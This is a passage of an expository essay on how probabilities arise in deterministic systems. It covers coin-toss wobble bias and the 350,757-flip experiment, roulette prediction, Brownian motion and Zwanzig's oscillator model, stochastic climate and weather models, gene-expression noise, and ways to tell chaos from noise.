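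George estimates that a person tosses a coin upward at about 4 metres per second, which keeps it in the air for 0.82 seconds. At 20 turns per second, it makes 16.3 turns and lands tails. If it spins 3% faster or slower, it lands heads. On a graph of upward speed u against spin rate ω, the launches that give heads and tails form alternating strips, which narrow as both speeds increase. Butterfield calls the pattern a "hyperbolic zebra" because the boundaries are hyperbolas. Keller proved that, for any continuous density of launches, the probability of heads approaches 1/2 as the speeds increase without limit.

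Real tosses have finite speed, so we also need to know how close the probability of heads is to 1/2 for an ordinary toss. We can treat the coin as a wheel with two arcs, each half a turn wide. If the total rotation has a triangular density spread over about 10 turns, the bound guarantees only that the probabilities of heads and tails differ by no more than about 0.1. The actual difference is less than 0.01, because the contributions from the rising and falling sides of the triangle nearly cancel.

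### The wobble

In Keller's model, the coin turns perfectly end over end. Most people also give a coin some spin in its own plane, like a pizza, which makes it wobble. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery modeled such a coin and predicted that, when caught in the hand, it will land with the same side up as it started slightly more than half the time.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* explains the geometry with an imaginary arrow, one unit long, that sticks straight out of the face that was up at the start. While the coin is in the air, its angular momentum, which combines the amount of spin with its direction, stays constant. The arrow circles round this fixed direction at a constant angle ψ. If φ is how far round the circle the arrow has gone, the height of its tip above the coin's centre is

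cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos φ.

The starting side is up when this is positive. The second term is positive for half of each cycle and negative for the other half. The first term is never negative, so it raises the whole curve, and the starting side is up for more than half of the time unless ψ is exactly 90°. If the tosser is equally likely to catch the coin at any point in the cycle, the probability that it lands on its starting side is

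p = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

for angles between 45° and 90°. At smaller angles, p = 1.

| Angle ψ | Probability of landing on the starting side |
|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 |
| 85° | 0.502 |
| 80° | 0.510 |
| 60° | 0.608 |
| 45° or less | 1 |

A coin in the last row never turns over, although it may appear to. In Science News, Holmes says the researchers were sometimes fooled themselves, and Keller says some people can throw a coin this way.

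The method of arbitrary functions accounts for only part of this result. In a vigorous toss, small differences in speed and timing spread φ almost evenly round the cycle. But ψ stays constant in the air, so differences in how people launch the coin are not smoothed out. The size of the bias therefore has to be measured from real tosses. From 27 flips filmed with a high-speed camera, Diaconis and colleagues estimated a probability of about 51%. *Dynamics and Probability in the Toss of a Coin* (2023) gives 50.83%.

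The bias favours whichever side starts facing up. If that side is heads half the time, the probability of heads is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. The model also ignores bouncing. *Chaotic dynamics of a bouncing coin* (2016) proves that a simplified two-dimensional coin can move *chaotically* when it bounces, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially even though its motion is deterministic. Spinning a coin on its edge gives different odds. Diaconis told Science News that a spun penny lands tails about 80% of the time because the extra metal on the head side shifts its centre of mass.

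### A test with 350,757 flips

A bias of one percentage point is hard to detect. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads has a standard deviation of half a point, so the bias would be only two standard deviations. Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, suggests a cautious figure of about 250,000 tosses to tell 51% from 50% with confidence. The famous long records of coin tosses did not help, mostly because nobody had recorded which side started up. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku did record it for 20,000 tosses each, and their coins landed on the starting side 51.2% and 50.1% of the time.

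Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) organised a much larger test, reported in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 kinds, some of them in "marathons" of up to 12 hours. They caught the coins in their hands, recorded both sides and filmed themselves. Of 350,757 flips, 178,079 (50.8%) landed on the starting side. The 95% credible interval (a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the statistical model) was 50.6% to 50.9%. The excess over one half is about nine standard deviations. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, as the mechanical model predicts when the starting side varies.

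The individual results ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. We would expect some variation if people's coins wobble by different amounts. The wobble model does not allow a probability below 50%, and the data do not clearly contradict this, because the credible interval included 50% for every person who scored below 50%. Four people scored above 53%, each with fewer than 4,000 flips. Leaving them out reduced the overall figure to 50.6%, which is still above one half.

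The bias also declined as people made more tosses. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it began at about 51.5% and might almost disappear after 10,000 flips, or roughly ten hours. Practice may have produced cleaner tosses, but tiredness or loss of attention could also explain the decline. The decline helps explain why the bias seemed to vary so much from person to person, since some people stopped early and others continued long after their bias had faded.

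The tossing has drawn two main criticisms. First, the participants knew the hypothesis, so some might have influenced their results, deliberately or not. Bartoš and colleagues found nothing suspicious in the recordings but could not rule this out. Second, a researcher named McGaw watched the videos and found that the people with the most extreme results tossed visibly worse than the others. This fits the model, since a poor toss wobbles more, but it makes the average less informative about a good toss. McGaw also collected ten flips from each of 820 people, and 50.87% landed on the starting side. On its own this is weak evidence, about 1.6 standard deviations above one half.

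The experiment gives strong evidence for a small same-side bias of about the predicted size. It gives only indirect evidence that wobbling causes the bias, because the recordings were not good enough to measure how much each person's coins wobbled. Filming the same people's tosses with high-speed cameras would test the cause more directly.

The bias is large enough to matter to a gambler. In the preprint of the study, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) calculate that someone who knew the starting side and made 1,000 one-dollar bets would gain 19 dollars on average. They use an estimate of 51.0%, which allows for differences between people. A casino would make about 27 dollars from the same number of bets on single-zero roulette.

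### Predicting roulette from the ball's speed

Casinos traditionally accept roulette bets for some time after the ball has started moving, so a gambler can measure its motion before betting. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) investigated whether such measurements are enough to make a profit. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and a successful bet on one of them returns 36 times the stake. The expected return on a random bet is therefore 36/37 − 1, or −2.7%.

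The ball first rolls round the outer rim of a sloping track, and friction slows it at a nearly constant rate. On a level table it always leaves the rim at the same angular speed, given by

(angular speed)² = (g/r) tan α,

where r is the radius of its path and α is the slope of the track. Someone who has measured the ball's speed and the rate at which it is slowing can calculate when and where it will leave the rim. It then spirals down until it hits one of several metal deflectors. The wheel turns in the opposite direction and slows steadily, so its position at that moment is also predictable. Small and Tse treated the later bounces as random.

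In their simpler test, they timed the ball and wheel by hand as each passed a fixed point, and predicted which half of the wheel the ball would stop in. They were right in 13 of 22 trials. A correct bet on 18 pockets doubles the stake, so the expected return was 2 × 13/22 − 1, or +18%. The paper reports a return of at least 18%, but 22 trials are far too few to support "at least", because the standard deviation of the estimate is about 21 percentage points. Someone guessing at random would get 13 or more right about 22% of the time, although the paper puts this below 15%. They also predicted the exact pocket three times, when random guessing would average fewer than one success.

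A second test used a camera above the wheel for 700 spins. The predicted pocket came up more often than expected by chance, and a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before it came up less often. Both results fell outside the range that would contain 99% of chance results, and with 37 pockets we would expect fewer than one such exception by chance. But the results for 30 of the pockets stayed within the range for 90% of chance results, so the bounces had removed most of the advantage. The camera test is better evidence of predictability than the hand-timed trials, but it does not establish a return of 18%.

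Small and Tse also describe several attempts to predict roulette in casinos. The mathematician Edward Thorp, working with Claude Shannon, found that a tilt of 0.2° made the ball much more likely to leave the rim from one side. Thorp claimed an expected return of 15% on such wheels, and 44% with a pocket-sized computer. In the late 1970s the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard took a computer hidden in a shoe to Las Vegas. In 2004 the police arrested three gamblers who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones. The gamblers had broken no law and kept the money. These stories are weaker evidence than controlled trials, since unsuccessful gamblers attract less attention. Casinos can reduce any advantage by slightly changing the wheel or how the croupier launches the ball.

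### Ignorance of the launch

According to classical mechanics, the complete state λ of a coin and its surroundings just after it leaves the hand fixes the result, so the usual 1/2 is epistemic. Diaconis's machine is direct evidence for this, because the results stopped varying when the launches did. The other experiments show that knowing even part of λ changes the odds. Knowing which side started up raises the probability of that side to about 51%, and knowing the speeds of a roulette ball and wheel makes some pockets more likely than others. These results concern what happens after the launch, so they leave open whether chance affected how the person's hand moved.

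The usual odds are also more stable than most expressions of ignorance. One person may expect a weak spin and another a strong one, but both should give red a probability close to 1/2 if their uncertainty is spread smoothly over many arcs. The method also avoids the difficulty in the wine-and-water puzzle. Treating all speeds as equally likely gives nearly the same odds for red as treating all squared speeds as equally likely, because both densities are smooth enough.

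The smooth spread is an assumption that mechanics alone does not justify, and philosophers disagree about what does. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, considers the arbitrary functions themselves of little philosophical use. Butterfield points out that for any number of arcs, a sufficiently irregular density can make red almost certain. Such a density would have to rise at the red arcs and fall at the black ones, which is unlikely for an ordinary croupier but possible for someone who can control each spin precisely.

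The derivation fails if a machine makes the spread of total rotation too narrow. If it spins the 36-arc wheel so consistently that the total rotation has a triangular density only a tenth of a turn wide, the bound is about 0.56, which allows red a probability as high as 0.78. If the spread is narrower than one arc, the machine can produce the same colour every time. A person can do this too if the arcs are wide and the spin is slow. A skilled coin tosser can instead choose a small angle ψ, so that the coin wobbles without turning over.

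Even when the odds for one spin are correct, the spins may not be independent. Suppose a very consistent machine starts the wheel from the same position every time, and someone sets its strength unpredictably each morning and then leaves it alone. Before the first spin, red has a probability close to 1/2, but after it, anyone who knows how the machine works can predict the colour of every other spin that day. Multiplying 1/2 by itself to find the probability of a run of reds requires a smooth spread for the whole series of launches, with enough variation from one spin to the next.

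## Using noise in place of the parts a model leaves out

For a coin or a roulette wheel, we can write equations for the whole system and need a probability only for the launch. Most systems have too many parts for this. A sphere one micrometre across floating in air collides with about 10¹⁶ molecules every second (Li and Raizen, 2012, *Brownian motion at short time scales*). A modeller who cares only about the sphere can keep its equation of motion and replace the molecules with a *noise term*, a random quantity. The result is a *stochastic process*, a mathematical model that gives probabilities for sequences of outcomes.

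### Brownian motion and Langevin's equation

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown watched tiny particles from pollen move about in water without ever coming to rest. Powdered wood and nickel did the same. Albert Einstein explained in 1905 that moving water molecules push such particles around. Displacements to the left and right cancel on average, but the mean squared displacement along one axis grows in proportion to time:

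⟨Δx²⟩ = 2Dt, where D = k_BT/(6πηa).

The angle brackets denote an average over many particles, T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, η is the viscosity of the fluid and a is the particle's radius.

For a sphere of radius 0.5 micrometres in water at 20 °C, k_BT is about 4.05 × 10⁻²¹ joules and η about 0.001 pascal-seconds, so D is about 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second. After one second, the typical displacement √(2Dt) is 0.93 micrometres, roughly the sphere's width. After 100 seconds it is only ten times as large. Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the formula. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues recount in *Brownian motion and diffusion* that measuring D also gave a value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, and helped convince physicists that atoms exist. The randomness in Einstein's formula represented something physical that nobody could yet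 see.

The French physicist Paul Langevin derived the same result in 1908 by a method he called "infinitely more simple". In the translation by Lemons and Gythiel (1997), *Paul Langevin's 1908 paper "On the Theory of Brownian Motion"*, he applies Newton's second law to a single particle of mass m:

m d²x/dt² = −6πηa dx/dt + X(t).

The first term on the right is the average drag of the fluid, and X is whatever the average leaves out. Langevin assumed only that X was as often positive as negative, and strong enough to keep the particle moving despite the drag. He multiplied the equation by x and averaged over many particles. The term containing X averages to zero because X is irregular, and the theory of heat gives the average of m(dx/dt)² as k_BT. This leaves an equation for the growth rate of ⟨x²⟩, which soon settles at k_BT/(3πηa), or 2D.

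Drag substantially changes the velocity of a silica sphere of the size above in about 0.1 microseconds. Over much shorter times the sphere moves almost in a straight line, typically at 2 millimetres per second. Einstein's formula fails at these times, since it implies an average speed of √(2D/t), which grows without limit as the interval t shrinks. In 1900 Felix Exner measured the speeds of Brownian particles and got values almost 1,000 times too small, because he had actually measured how far the particles got after many changes of direction.

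### Zwanzig's oscillators

Langevin had to assume the properties of his random force. In 1973 the physicist Robert Zwanzig introduced a model from which they can be derived exactly. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, works through it step by step. A particle with position x and momentum p interacts with a large number of oscillators, which behave like weights on springs. Oscillator j has mass 1, frequency ωⱼ and position qⱼ, and a constant γⱼ measures how strongly it is coupled to the particle. Everything obeys Newton's laws, and each oscillator follows the equation

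d²qⱼ/dt² + ωⱼ²qⱼ = γⱼx(t).

Its motion is therefore the sum of the swing it would have made anyway, which depends on its starting position and momentum, and a response to everything the particle has done since the start. Substituting this solution into the particle's own equation eliminates the oscillators:

dp/dt = −dU/dx − ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s) p(s)/m ds + f(t).

U is the potential energy of any other force on the particle. The integral is friction with memory. When the particle moves, it disturbs the oscillators, and they push back on it later. The function K determines how much each past moment counts:

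K(t) = Σ (γⱼ²/ωⱼ²) cos ωⱼt.

The last term, f, looks like noise when there are many oscillators, but its formula contains nothing random:

f(t) = Σ γⱼ {[qⱼ(0) − γⱼx(0)/ωⱼ²] cos ωⱼt + [pⱼ(0)/ωⱼ] sin ωⱼt}.

Since a sine is a shifted cosine, f is a sum of cosines whose sizes and phases depend only on the starting state. With a single oscillator of known frequency, measuring f at two moments would generally be enough to predict it forever. With N oscillators, it would take 2N measurements, which is impossible in practice if N is close to the number of molecules in a glass of water.

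No probability has entered so far. It comes in when the modeller, not knowing the oscillators' starting positions and momenta, gives them the standard thermal distribution for temperature T. The average of f is then zero, and its values at two times are related by

⟨f(t)f(t′)⟩ = k_BT K(t − t′).

The same function K describes both the friction and the persistence of the random force, because the same oscillators produce both. Physicists call this a *fluctuation–dissipation relation*. He and Habib (2012) point out in *Chaos and Noise* that f is not noise for someone who knows the starting conditions precisely. The complete state λ includes those conditions and fixes the particle's whole path, so every probability in the model is epistemic.

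Zwanzig assumed deterministic oscillators, so the model proves only that noise can arise without fundamental chance. Chakraborty therefore goes too far in concluding that noise and randomness have no intrinsic status in the universe. Mechanics also does not supply the thermal distribution, just as it did not supply the smooth spread of spins for the roulette wheel.

The model doesn't rely on chaos either, since the oscillators swing at fixed frequencies. *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws* (Cencini, Cecconi and colleagues, 2008) describes other non-chaotic systems in which particles diffuse. Such systems are one reason why attempts to detect chaos in Brownian data are hard to interpret.

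### When memoryless noise is good enough

Langevin's equation is simpler than Zwanzig's. The drag depends only on the present velocity, and physicists now usually take the random force to be *white noise*, whose value at one moment gives no information about its value at any other. He and Habib give conditions under which Zwanzig's equation reduces to this form. There must be many oscillators, their number must rise with the square of the frequency up to a high cutoff, and the particle's momentum must hardly change in the time set by that cutoff. The cosines in K then fall out of step almost at once, and K shrinks to a narrow spike at zero. If γ is the drag coefficient (6πηa for a sphere), the relation becomes

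⟨f(t)f(t′)⟩ = 2γk_BT δ(t − t′),

where δ is an idealised spike with an area of 1.

The replacement is exact only for infinitely many oscillators. Cecconi and colleagues note that a finite number produce diffusion for a long but limited time. For example, if all the frequencies are multiples of a spacing Δω, f repeats exactly after a time 2π/Δω, which true noise would never do.

For real particles, the main requirement is that whatever the noise replaces must lose the effects of its past much faster than the particle responds. *Functionals in stochastic thermodynamics* (2019) puts the collision time of water molecules at about 10⁻¹³ seconds and the time scale on which a small suspended particle diffuses at about 0.005 seconds, which is 50 billion times longer. However, the effects of past motion last much longer than a collision, because a moving sphere drags the surrounding water along, and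 this water keeps flowing and pushes back on the sphere. The flow develops over a time of about a²/ν, where ν is the viscosity divided by the density. For the sphere in our example, this is 0.25 microseconds, longer than the 0.1 microseconds in which drag changes its velocity. White noise is therefore an excellent approximation for the sphere's position after a second, but a poor one for changes in its velocity within a microsecond.

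Franosch, Grimm and colleagues (2011) observed the effect in *Resonances arising from hydrodynamic memory in Brownian motion*. They held a resin sphere, 1 or 1.5 micrometres in radius, in a tightly focused laser beam and recorded its position a million times a second for about 50 seconds. For the clearest measurements they used acetone instead of water, because the flow lasted about three microseconds in it, long enough for their equipment to resolve. The sphere's fluctuations peaked in strength at a particular frequency and matched a theory that includes the fluid's memory. With memoryless noise and ordinary drag, they would have become steadily weaker at higher frequencies.

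Franosch and colleagues also calculated how the random force itself was correlated over time. *On the colour of thermal noise in fluids* (2013) disputes this calculation for treating the sphere's position as a direct record of the force and neglecting friction. Both sides agree that there is some memory but disagree about its form.

A modeller who doesn't know the mechanism can check for similar problems by subtracting the change the model predicted at each step from the change that occurred. If the noise is memoryless, these errors should be uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the model's variance over longer periods will be wrong even if its variance for a single step is right. Suppose the correlation between successive random pushes is 0.5 and halves with each additional step between them. Over many steps, the variance of their sum is three times what it would be for independent pushes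 of the same size, so the memoryless model underestimates the typical displacement by a factor of about 1.7.

The mean squared velocity in thermal equilibrium provides another check. It is c/(2γm), where c is the strength of the noise (the number multiplying δ), and it must equal k_BT/m. Doubling c without changing the drag would make a particle in water at 293 kelvin move as if the water were at 586 kelvin.

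A model can pass these tests and still predict the wrong response when something pushes the system. *On interpretation of force measurements in fluids* (2012) calculates how a particle drifts under a constant force if the fluid has memory. The particle approaches its final speed much more slowly than Langevin's equation predicts, so an experimenter who used that equation to infer the force from the drift could get a significantly wrong answer. Such an error may not show up in a record of undisturbed fluctuations, which matters whenever people want to use a model to predict the effects of an intervention.

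### Weather as noise in the climate

In *Stochastic climate models*, Hasselmann (1976) applied the same reasoning to the climate. The oceans, ice and vegetation take months, years or longer to change, while the weather changes within days. Earlier simple climate models kept only the average effect of the weather on the slow parts. Most of them settled into a constant state, so their users had to attribute climatic variation to outside causes, such as changes in sunlight or volcanic dust. Hasselmann kept the fluctuations around the average and treated them as random forcing. The ocean then responds to daily weather much as a Brownian particle responds to the molecules that strike it.

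Suppose, for illustration, that each week's weather independently warms or cools a patch of ocean by 0.1 °C. After 100 weeks the typical departure is √100 × 0.1, or 1 °C, which is ten times the change in any single week, and it keeps growing with the square root of time. Variations at one-tenth the frequency have 100 times the spectral density (variance per unit of frequency). Scientists call such a spectrum "red", and Hasselmann noted that climate records also have more variance at lower frequencies.

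The real climate does not drift without limit, so something must restrain it. If the patch of ocean also loses 5% of its departure from its average temperature every week, the typical departure levels off at about 0.32 °C. Hasselmann argued that the important task was to find the feedbacks that damp small disturbances, whereas many researchers had been looking for feedbacks that amplify them.

Hasselmann and Claude Frankignoul tested the idea on sea-surface temperatures. *A data-driven framework for dimensionality reduction and causal inference in climate fields* (2023) credits them with showing that a linear model with white noise explains the statistics of these temperatures to a first approximation. This is good evidence that ordinary weather can produce slow variation in the ocean, but weaker evidence that it produced any particular warm decade, because other mechanisms can also generate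 red spectra.

The analogy with Brownian motion is also imperfect. Weather is not in thermal equilibrium, so no temperature determines the strength of the noise, and modellers have to estimate that strength from observations or detailed simulations. The time scales of weather and climate are also much closer together than those in Brownian motion. *A non-autonomous framework for climate change and extreme weather events increase* (2024) considers a ratio of about 1 to 100 and finds the simplest mathematical derivation unrealistic at that ratio. It follows Hasselmann's proposal but adds the random term directly to its temperature equation instead of deriving it from the weather.

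### Random terms in weather forecasts

Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are often several kilometres wide. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than this, so modellers estimate their effect on each box from the box's average wind, temperature and humidity. The formulas they use are called *parametrizations*. Traditionally these have been deterministic, so the same averages always give the same estimate, even though two boxes with the same averages can contain different clouds. Random parametrizations let the estimate vary. *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) traces their use back to Hasselmann's work and notes that some are in operational use.

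A widely used method multiplies the combined effect of the parametrized processes by 1 + r, where r is a random number. If the formulas would warm a box by 2 °C, r = 0.3 makes this 2.6 °C and r = −0.3 makes it 1.4 °C. Neighbouring boxes get similar values of r, which change gradually over hours, days or weeks, because an error in simulating a storm in one box will probably extend to the next box and still be there an hour later. If the noise were independent in every box, most of its effect would average out.

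Forecasters run the model many times, with different starting states and different random numbers. The variation among these runs, the *spread*, should indicate how wrong the forecast is likely to be. If the ensemble of runs is reliable and has many members, the mean squared error of its average forecast is about equal to the variance of the members. If the typical error is 2 °C but the typical spread is only 1.4 °C, the variance is about half what it should be, and the forecasts are overconfident. Varying only the starting states tends to produce too little spread, because every run has the same model faults. Random parametrizations increase the spread as the forecast proceeds, which improves the probabilities, particularly in the tropics, where small-scale clouds have a large influence. They improve the accuracy of the average forecast much less. It is also easy to increase the spread without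 improving the probabilities, so forecasters need a scoring rule to check whether the extra variation falls on the days and places where errors are large.

In November 2024 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts changed its physics-based ensemble to a method that varies uncertain quantities inside the formulas, such as how readily a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. This makes it clearer what each random number represents. In July 2025 the centre also began running an operational ensemble based on a neural network. The network receives random numbers as it makes each forecast, and its training rewards ensembles whose spread matches their errors. The training determines how the network uses this noise, and nobody specifies which missing process the noise stands for.

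Both systems normally get their random numbers from a deterministic pseudorandom generator, so the improvement in their forecasts cannot be evidence that clouds are fundamentally random.

### Two reporters in one cell

Genetically identical bacteria in the same dish contain different amounts of the same protein. In 2002 the biologist Michael Elowitz and three colleagues published an experiment that separated two sources of this variation. They gave *Escherichia coli* two genes, one for a cyan fluorescent protein and one for a yellow one. Both genes had the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how often a cell reads a gene. They were also equally far from the point where the cell starts copying its chromosome. The researchers photographed the cells and measured both colours in each.

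If a cell has an unusually large supply of the machinery for making proteins, both colours should be bright. If chance encounters of molecules at one gene matter, one colour may be bright and the other dim. With c and y for the two brightnesses, scaled so that each averages 1 over all the cells, the two parts are

intrinsic² = ⟨(c − y)²⟩/2 and extrinsic² = ⟨cy⟩ − 1.

Intrinsic noise measures how much the colours differ within a cell, and extrinsic noise measures how far they vary together from cell to cell. Their squares add up to the total relative variance. In a strain without the protein that represses these promoters, intrinsic noise was about 5.5% of the mean and extrinsic noise about 5.4%, for a total of about 7.7%. Intrinsic noise was larger in cells that made less of the proteins, as we would expect if small numbers of molecules cause it, because a count that averages 100 typically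 varies by about 10%, and one that averages 10,000 by about 1%.

The intrinsic part of the noise is what remains once the state that the two genes share, such as the cell's supply of machinery, is given. The calculation is the same as for the atom in the labelled box, with this shared state in place of the label. Despite its name, intrinsic noise need not be fundamental, because it can still depend on the positions and speeds of individual molecules near each gene. If those molecules obeyed deterministic laws, conditioning on the complete state λ would remove the noise entirely.

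The division also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary. Variation in the number of RNA polymerases, the molecules that read genes, is extrinsic to one gene but arises inside the cell. If both reporters were on the same plasmid, a small ring of DNA that cells carry in varying numbers, extra plasmids would brighten both colours, so this variation would count as extrinsic. If the reporters were on two kinds of plasmid whose numbers varied independently, the same sort of variation would count as intrinsic. The experiment reliably separates shared causes from separate ones, which helps researchers decide where to look for a cause, but it doesn't test whether the variation is due to chance.

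### Stochastic realism

The opposite interpretation is that random terms in equations describe something real. Klimenko (2026), in *On stochastic realism and CP bias in diffractive dissociations*, calls this *stochastic realism* and contrasts it with *stochastic epistemicism*, which treats randomness as missing knowledge. A realist can accept that the probabilities for a coin toss reflect missing knowledge but holds that others are fundamental, such as those for measuring a quantum spin, Klimenko's standard example. Realists regard the increase of disorder in the world as a physical process, while epistemicists attribute it to our coarse descriptions.

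Von Storch (2026), in *A fusion of concepts*, also argues that randomness is real, but means something different by it. Von Storch calls a solution of a model random if its values at widely separated times are uncorrelated, even if the equations are completely deterministic. Von Storch argues that in a system such as the climate, which receives a steady supply of energy and loses energy by dissipation, dissipation over long periods removes the connection with the starting state. The mean and variance are averages over time along a single solution, so they do not depend on what anybody knows.

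This argument gives good reason to think that epistemic noise need not be imaginary or a matter of opinion. A person who could follow every water molecule would still find that Brownian particles spread at the rate 2D. But the argument doesn't establish that chance is fundamental, because von Storch's definition of randomness can include even the output of a pseudorandom number generator, which is deterministic.

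The most direct way to distinguish noise due to ignorance from fundamental chance is to measure more of what the model leaves out. If prediction errors shrink as the measurements improve, at least the part of the noise that disappeared was due to ignorance. A test of this kind with Diaconis's coin machine showed that at least some of the noise in coin tosses is due to ignorance. If the errors stop shrinking, the remaining noise may be chance, or it may come from something nobody has measured yet. The method soon becomes impractical in a liquid, because there are far too many molecules to measure.

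Another approach is to test a specific theory of where the randomness comes from. In Zwanzig's model, the surroundings that supply the random force also supply the friction that balances it. If nature gave a free particle random kicks without matching friction, the particle's average energy would increase steadily, and a sensitive experiment could detect this heating. Finding no heating would rule out kicks above a certain strength. Finding it would show that the known surroundings don't fully explain the particle's motion, but the cause could be an undiscovered background field rather than randomness in nature itself.

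Klimenko accepts a general form of this difficulty. One physicist may write random terms into the basic equations while another attributes the same fluctuations to a field that fills all of space, and the two accounts may predict exactly the same observations. Klimenko therefore holds that experiments can test particular physical theories but not stochastic realism or epistemicism as such. Klimenko gives the example of a difference of roughly 20% between certain proton–antiproton and proton–proton collisions. It might come from intrinsic randomness or from the surroundings, and further experiments would have to decide which.

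## Testing whether random-looking data hide a mechanism

A model with a noise term can fit a record of outcomes perfectly and still be wrong about what produced them. Analysing the record can show that the outcomes are biased, drift over time or depend on one another, but not what would have happened if someone had restarted the system from the same state. The record also contains nothing about quantities that nobody measured. Finding these things out requires an intervention or a new measurement.

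### A coin made from a formula

The *logistic map* is a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Ecologists use versions of it as a simple model of a population that grows when small and crashes when large. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.64, 0.922, 0.289, 0.822, 0.585, 0.971 and 0.113. Suppose a machine follows this rule but, instead of showing x, prints H when x is above 1/2 and T otherwise. For these eight numbers, including the starting 0.2, it prints THHTHHHT.

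For nearly all starting values, the letters have exactly the statistics of fair coin tosses. We can show this by writing x as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1. Since 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), each step doubles θ and drops any whole-number part. In binary, this removes the first digit of θ and moves the others one place to the left. Bricmont uses this doubling rule as an example of a deterministic system equivalent to a series of coin tosses, with one toss for each digit.

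The machine prints H when θ is between 1/4 and 3/4, which means that the first two binary digits of θ differ. Once the first digit is given, each record of n letters corresponds to exactly one choice of the next n digits. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, all these choices are equally likely, so each record has probability 1/2ⁿ. Some starts are exceptions, such as 0.75, where the value never changes and the machine prints H forever. Together the exceptions take up zero length on the line from 0 to 1, and from any other start every block of n letters appears with a long-run frequency of 1/2ⁿ.

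Therefore, no statistical test of the letters can distinguish this machine from a fair coin, however long the record is. Two other methods would reveal the difference. If the machine printed x to three decimal places, a graph of each value against the next would quickly show a parabola. If someone could reset x to its earlier value, the machine would print the same letters again.

Even someone who knows the rule can predict only a limited number of steps. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give the approximate limit for a chaotic system as

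T ≈ (1/L) ln(Δ/δ),

where δ is the error in the starting value, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, and L, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the average rate at which small errors grow. For the logistic map L is ln 2, because errors in θ double at each step. With a starting error of one millionth and an acceptable error of 0.1, prediction works for about 17 steps. Making the measurement a million times more precise adds only 20 more. Failure to predict the hundredth letter is therefore no evidence of chance, but success with the first ten would be strong evidence of a mechanism.

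### Werndl's equivalence results

The philosopher Charlotte Werndl has studied how general this situation is. *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (Werndl, 2009) calls a deterministic system and a stochastic process *observationally equivalent* if they have the same possible readings and give the same probability to every sequence of readings. The deterministic system's laws alone give no probabilities, so the comparison also needs a probability distribution over its starting states.

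Many deterministic systems match a stochastic process at a given level of observation. An instrument with finitely many readings gives the same reading for many different states, and these states can lead to different readings at the next step. Werndl proves that, for systems that meet two conditions, at least one reading of such an instrument has more than one possible successor, with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, however fine the instrument is. The conditions are that nearly all starting states have the same long-run averages, and that no region containing only some of the states returns exactly to itself after a fixed number of steps.

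Conversely, every stochastic process can be represented as a deterministic system. For a series of coin tosses, we can take the "state" to be the complete list of results, past and future. At each step, the system moves one place along the list, and we observe only the current entry. The system is deterministic only because its state already contains every result.

Some simple mechanical systems also use this trick. The *baker's system* stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the halves, as a baker might do with dough. Recording whether a point is in the left or right half at each step gives the same kind of sequence as tossing a fair coin. The binary digits of the point's horizontal position contain the future results, and those of its vertical position contain the past ones. A particle bouncing between suitably placed mirrors follows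 the same rule.

Werndl proves that several deterministic systems actually used in science match *Markov processes*, in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one, at every level of observation. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl, 2011) extends the results to systems that change continuously, such as a ball moving without friction on a table with rounded obstacles. Werndl concludes that we cannot choose between deterministic and indeterministic models by any general difference in their probability distributions.

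Finer observations and theory can still guide the choice. Two models that match at one level of observation can differ at a finer one, as the logistic map and the coin do when the machine prints decimals. Another stochastic process may match the finer readings, but if a modeller has to replace the process whenever the instruments improve, while the same deterministic equation keeps working, that is a good reason to prefer the equation. Newton's laws describe planets and pendulums as well as coins, so the mechanical model of a coin also has theoretical support that a list of its past and future results lacks.

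### Measuring entropy at finer and finer resolution

A record of measured values, unlike one of heads and tails, can be examined at different resolutions. Suppose we divide the possible values into cells of width ε, take a reading every τ seconds and write down which cell each reading falls in. A run of m readings becomes a "word" of m symbols. Let H_m be the Shannon entropy of the probability distribution over words of length m. The *ε-entropy* is the value that (H_{m+1} − H_m)/τ approaches as m grows. It measures how much information per unit of time new readings add to the earlier ones.

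In a chaotic system, the ε-entropy stops rising once ε is small enough. For the logistic map, it levels off at ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Finer readings contain more digits, but someone who knows the rule and the earlier readings can predict most of them. For noise, the extra digits can't be predicted this way, so the entropy keeps rising. If successive readings are independent, making ε ten times smaller adds ln 10, or about 2.3, per reading. For a Brownian path, the entropy rises as 1/ε² when the readings are frequent enough, so halving ε quadruples it. For regular motion, such as a sum of steady oscillations, the true value is zero.

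The test would separate chaos from noise if the data were unlimited. Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues explain in *Chaos or Noise* that with finite data the levelling off appears only below some upper scale, and that below some lower scale the record is too short to contain any information. The ratio of the upper scale to the lower one is at most N^(1/D), where N is the number of readings and D is roughly the number of dimensions the motion occupies. With 150,000 readings, this limit is 387 for a two-dimensional motion but only 3.3 for a ten-dimensional one. In a drop of water, where D is comparable to the number of molecules, no usable range remains between the two scales.

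Long words are another difficulty. Words must have more symbols than the motion has dimensions, but the number of possible words grows very quickly with length. With 100 cells, there are a million possible words of three readings, so most of them could not appear even once in a record of 150,000 readings.

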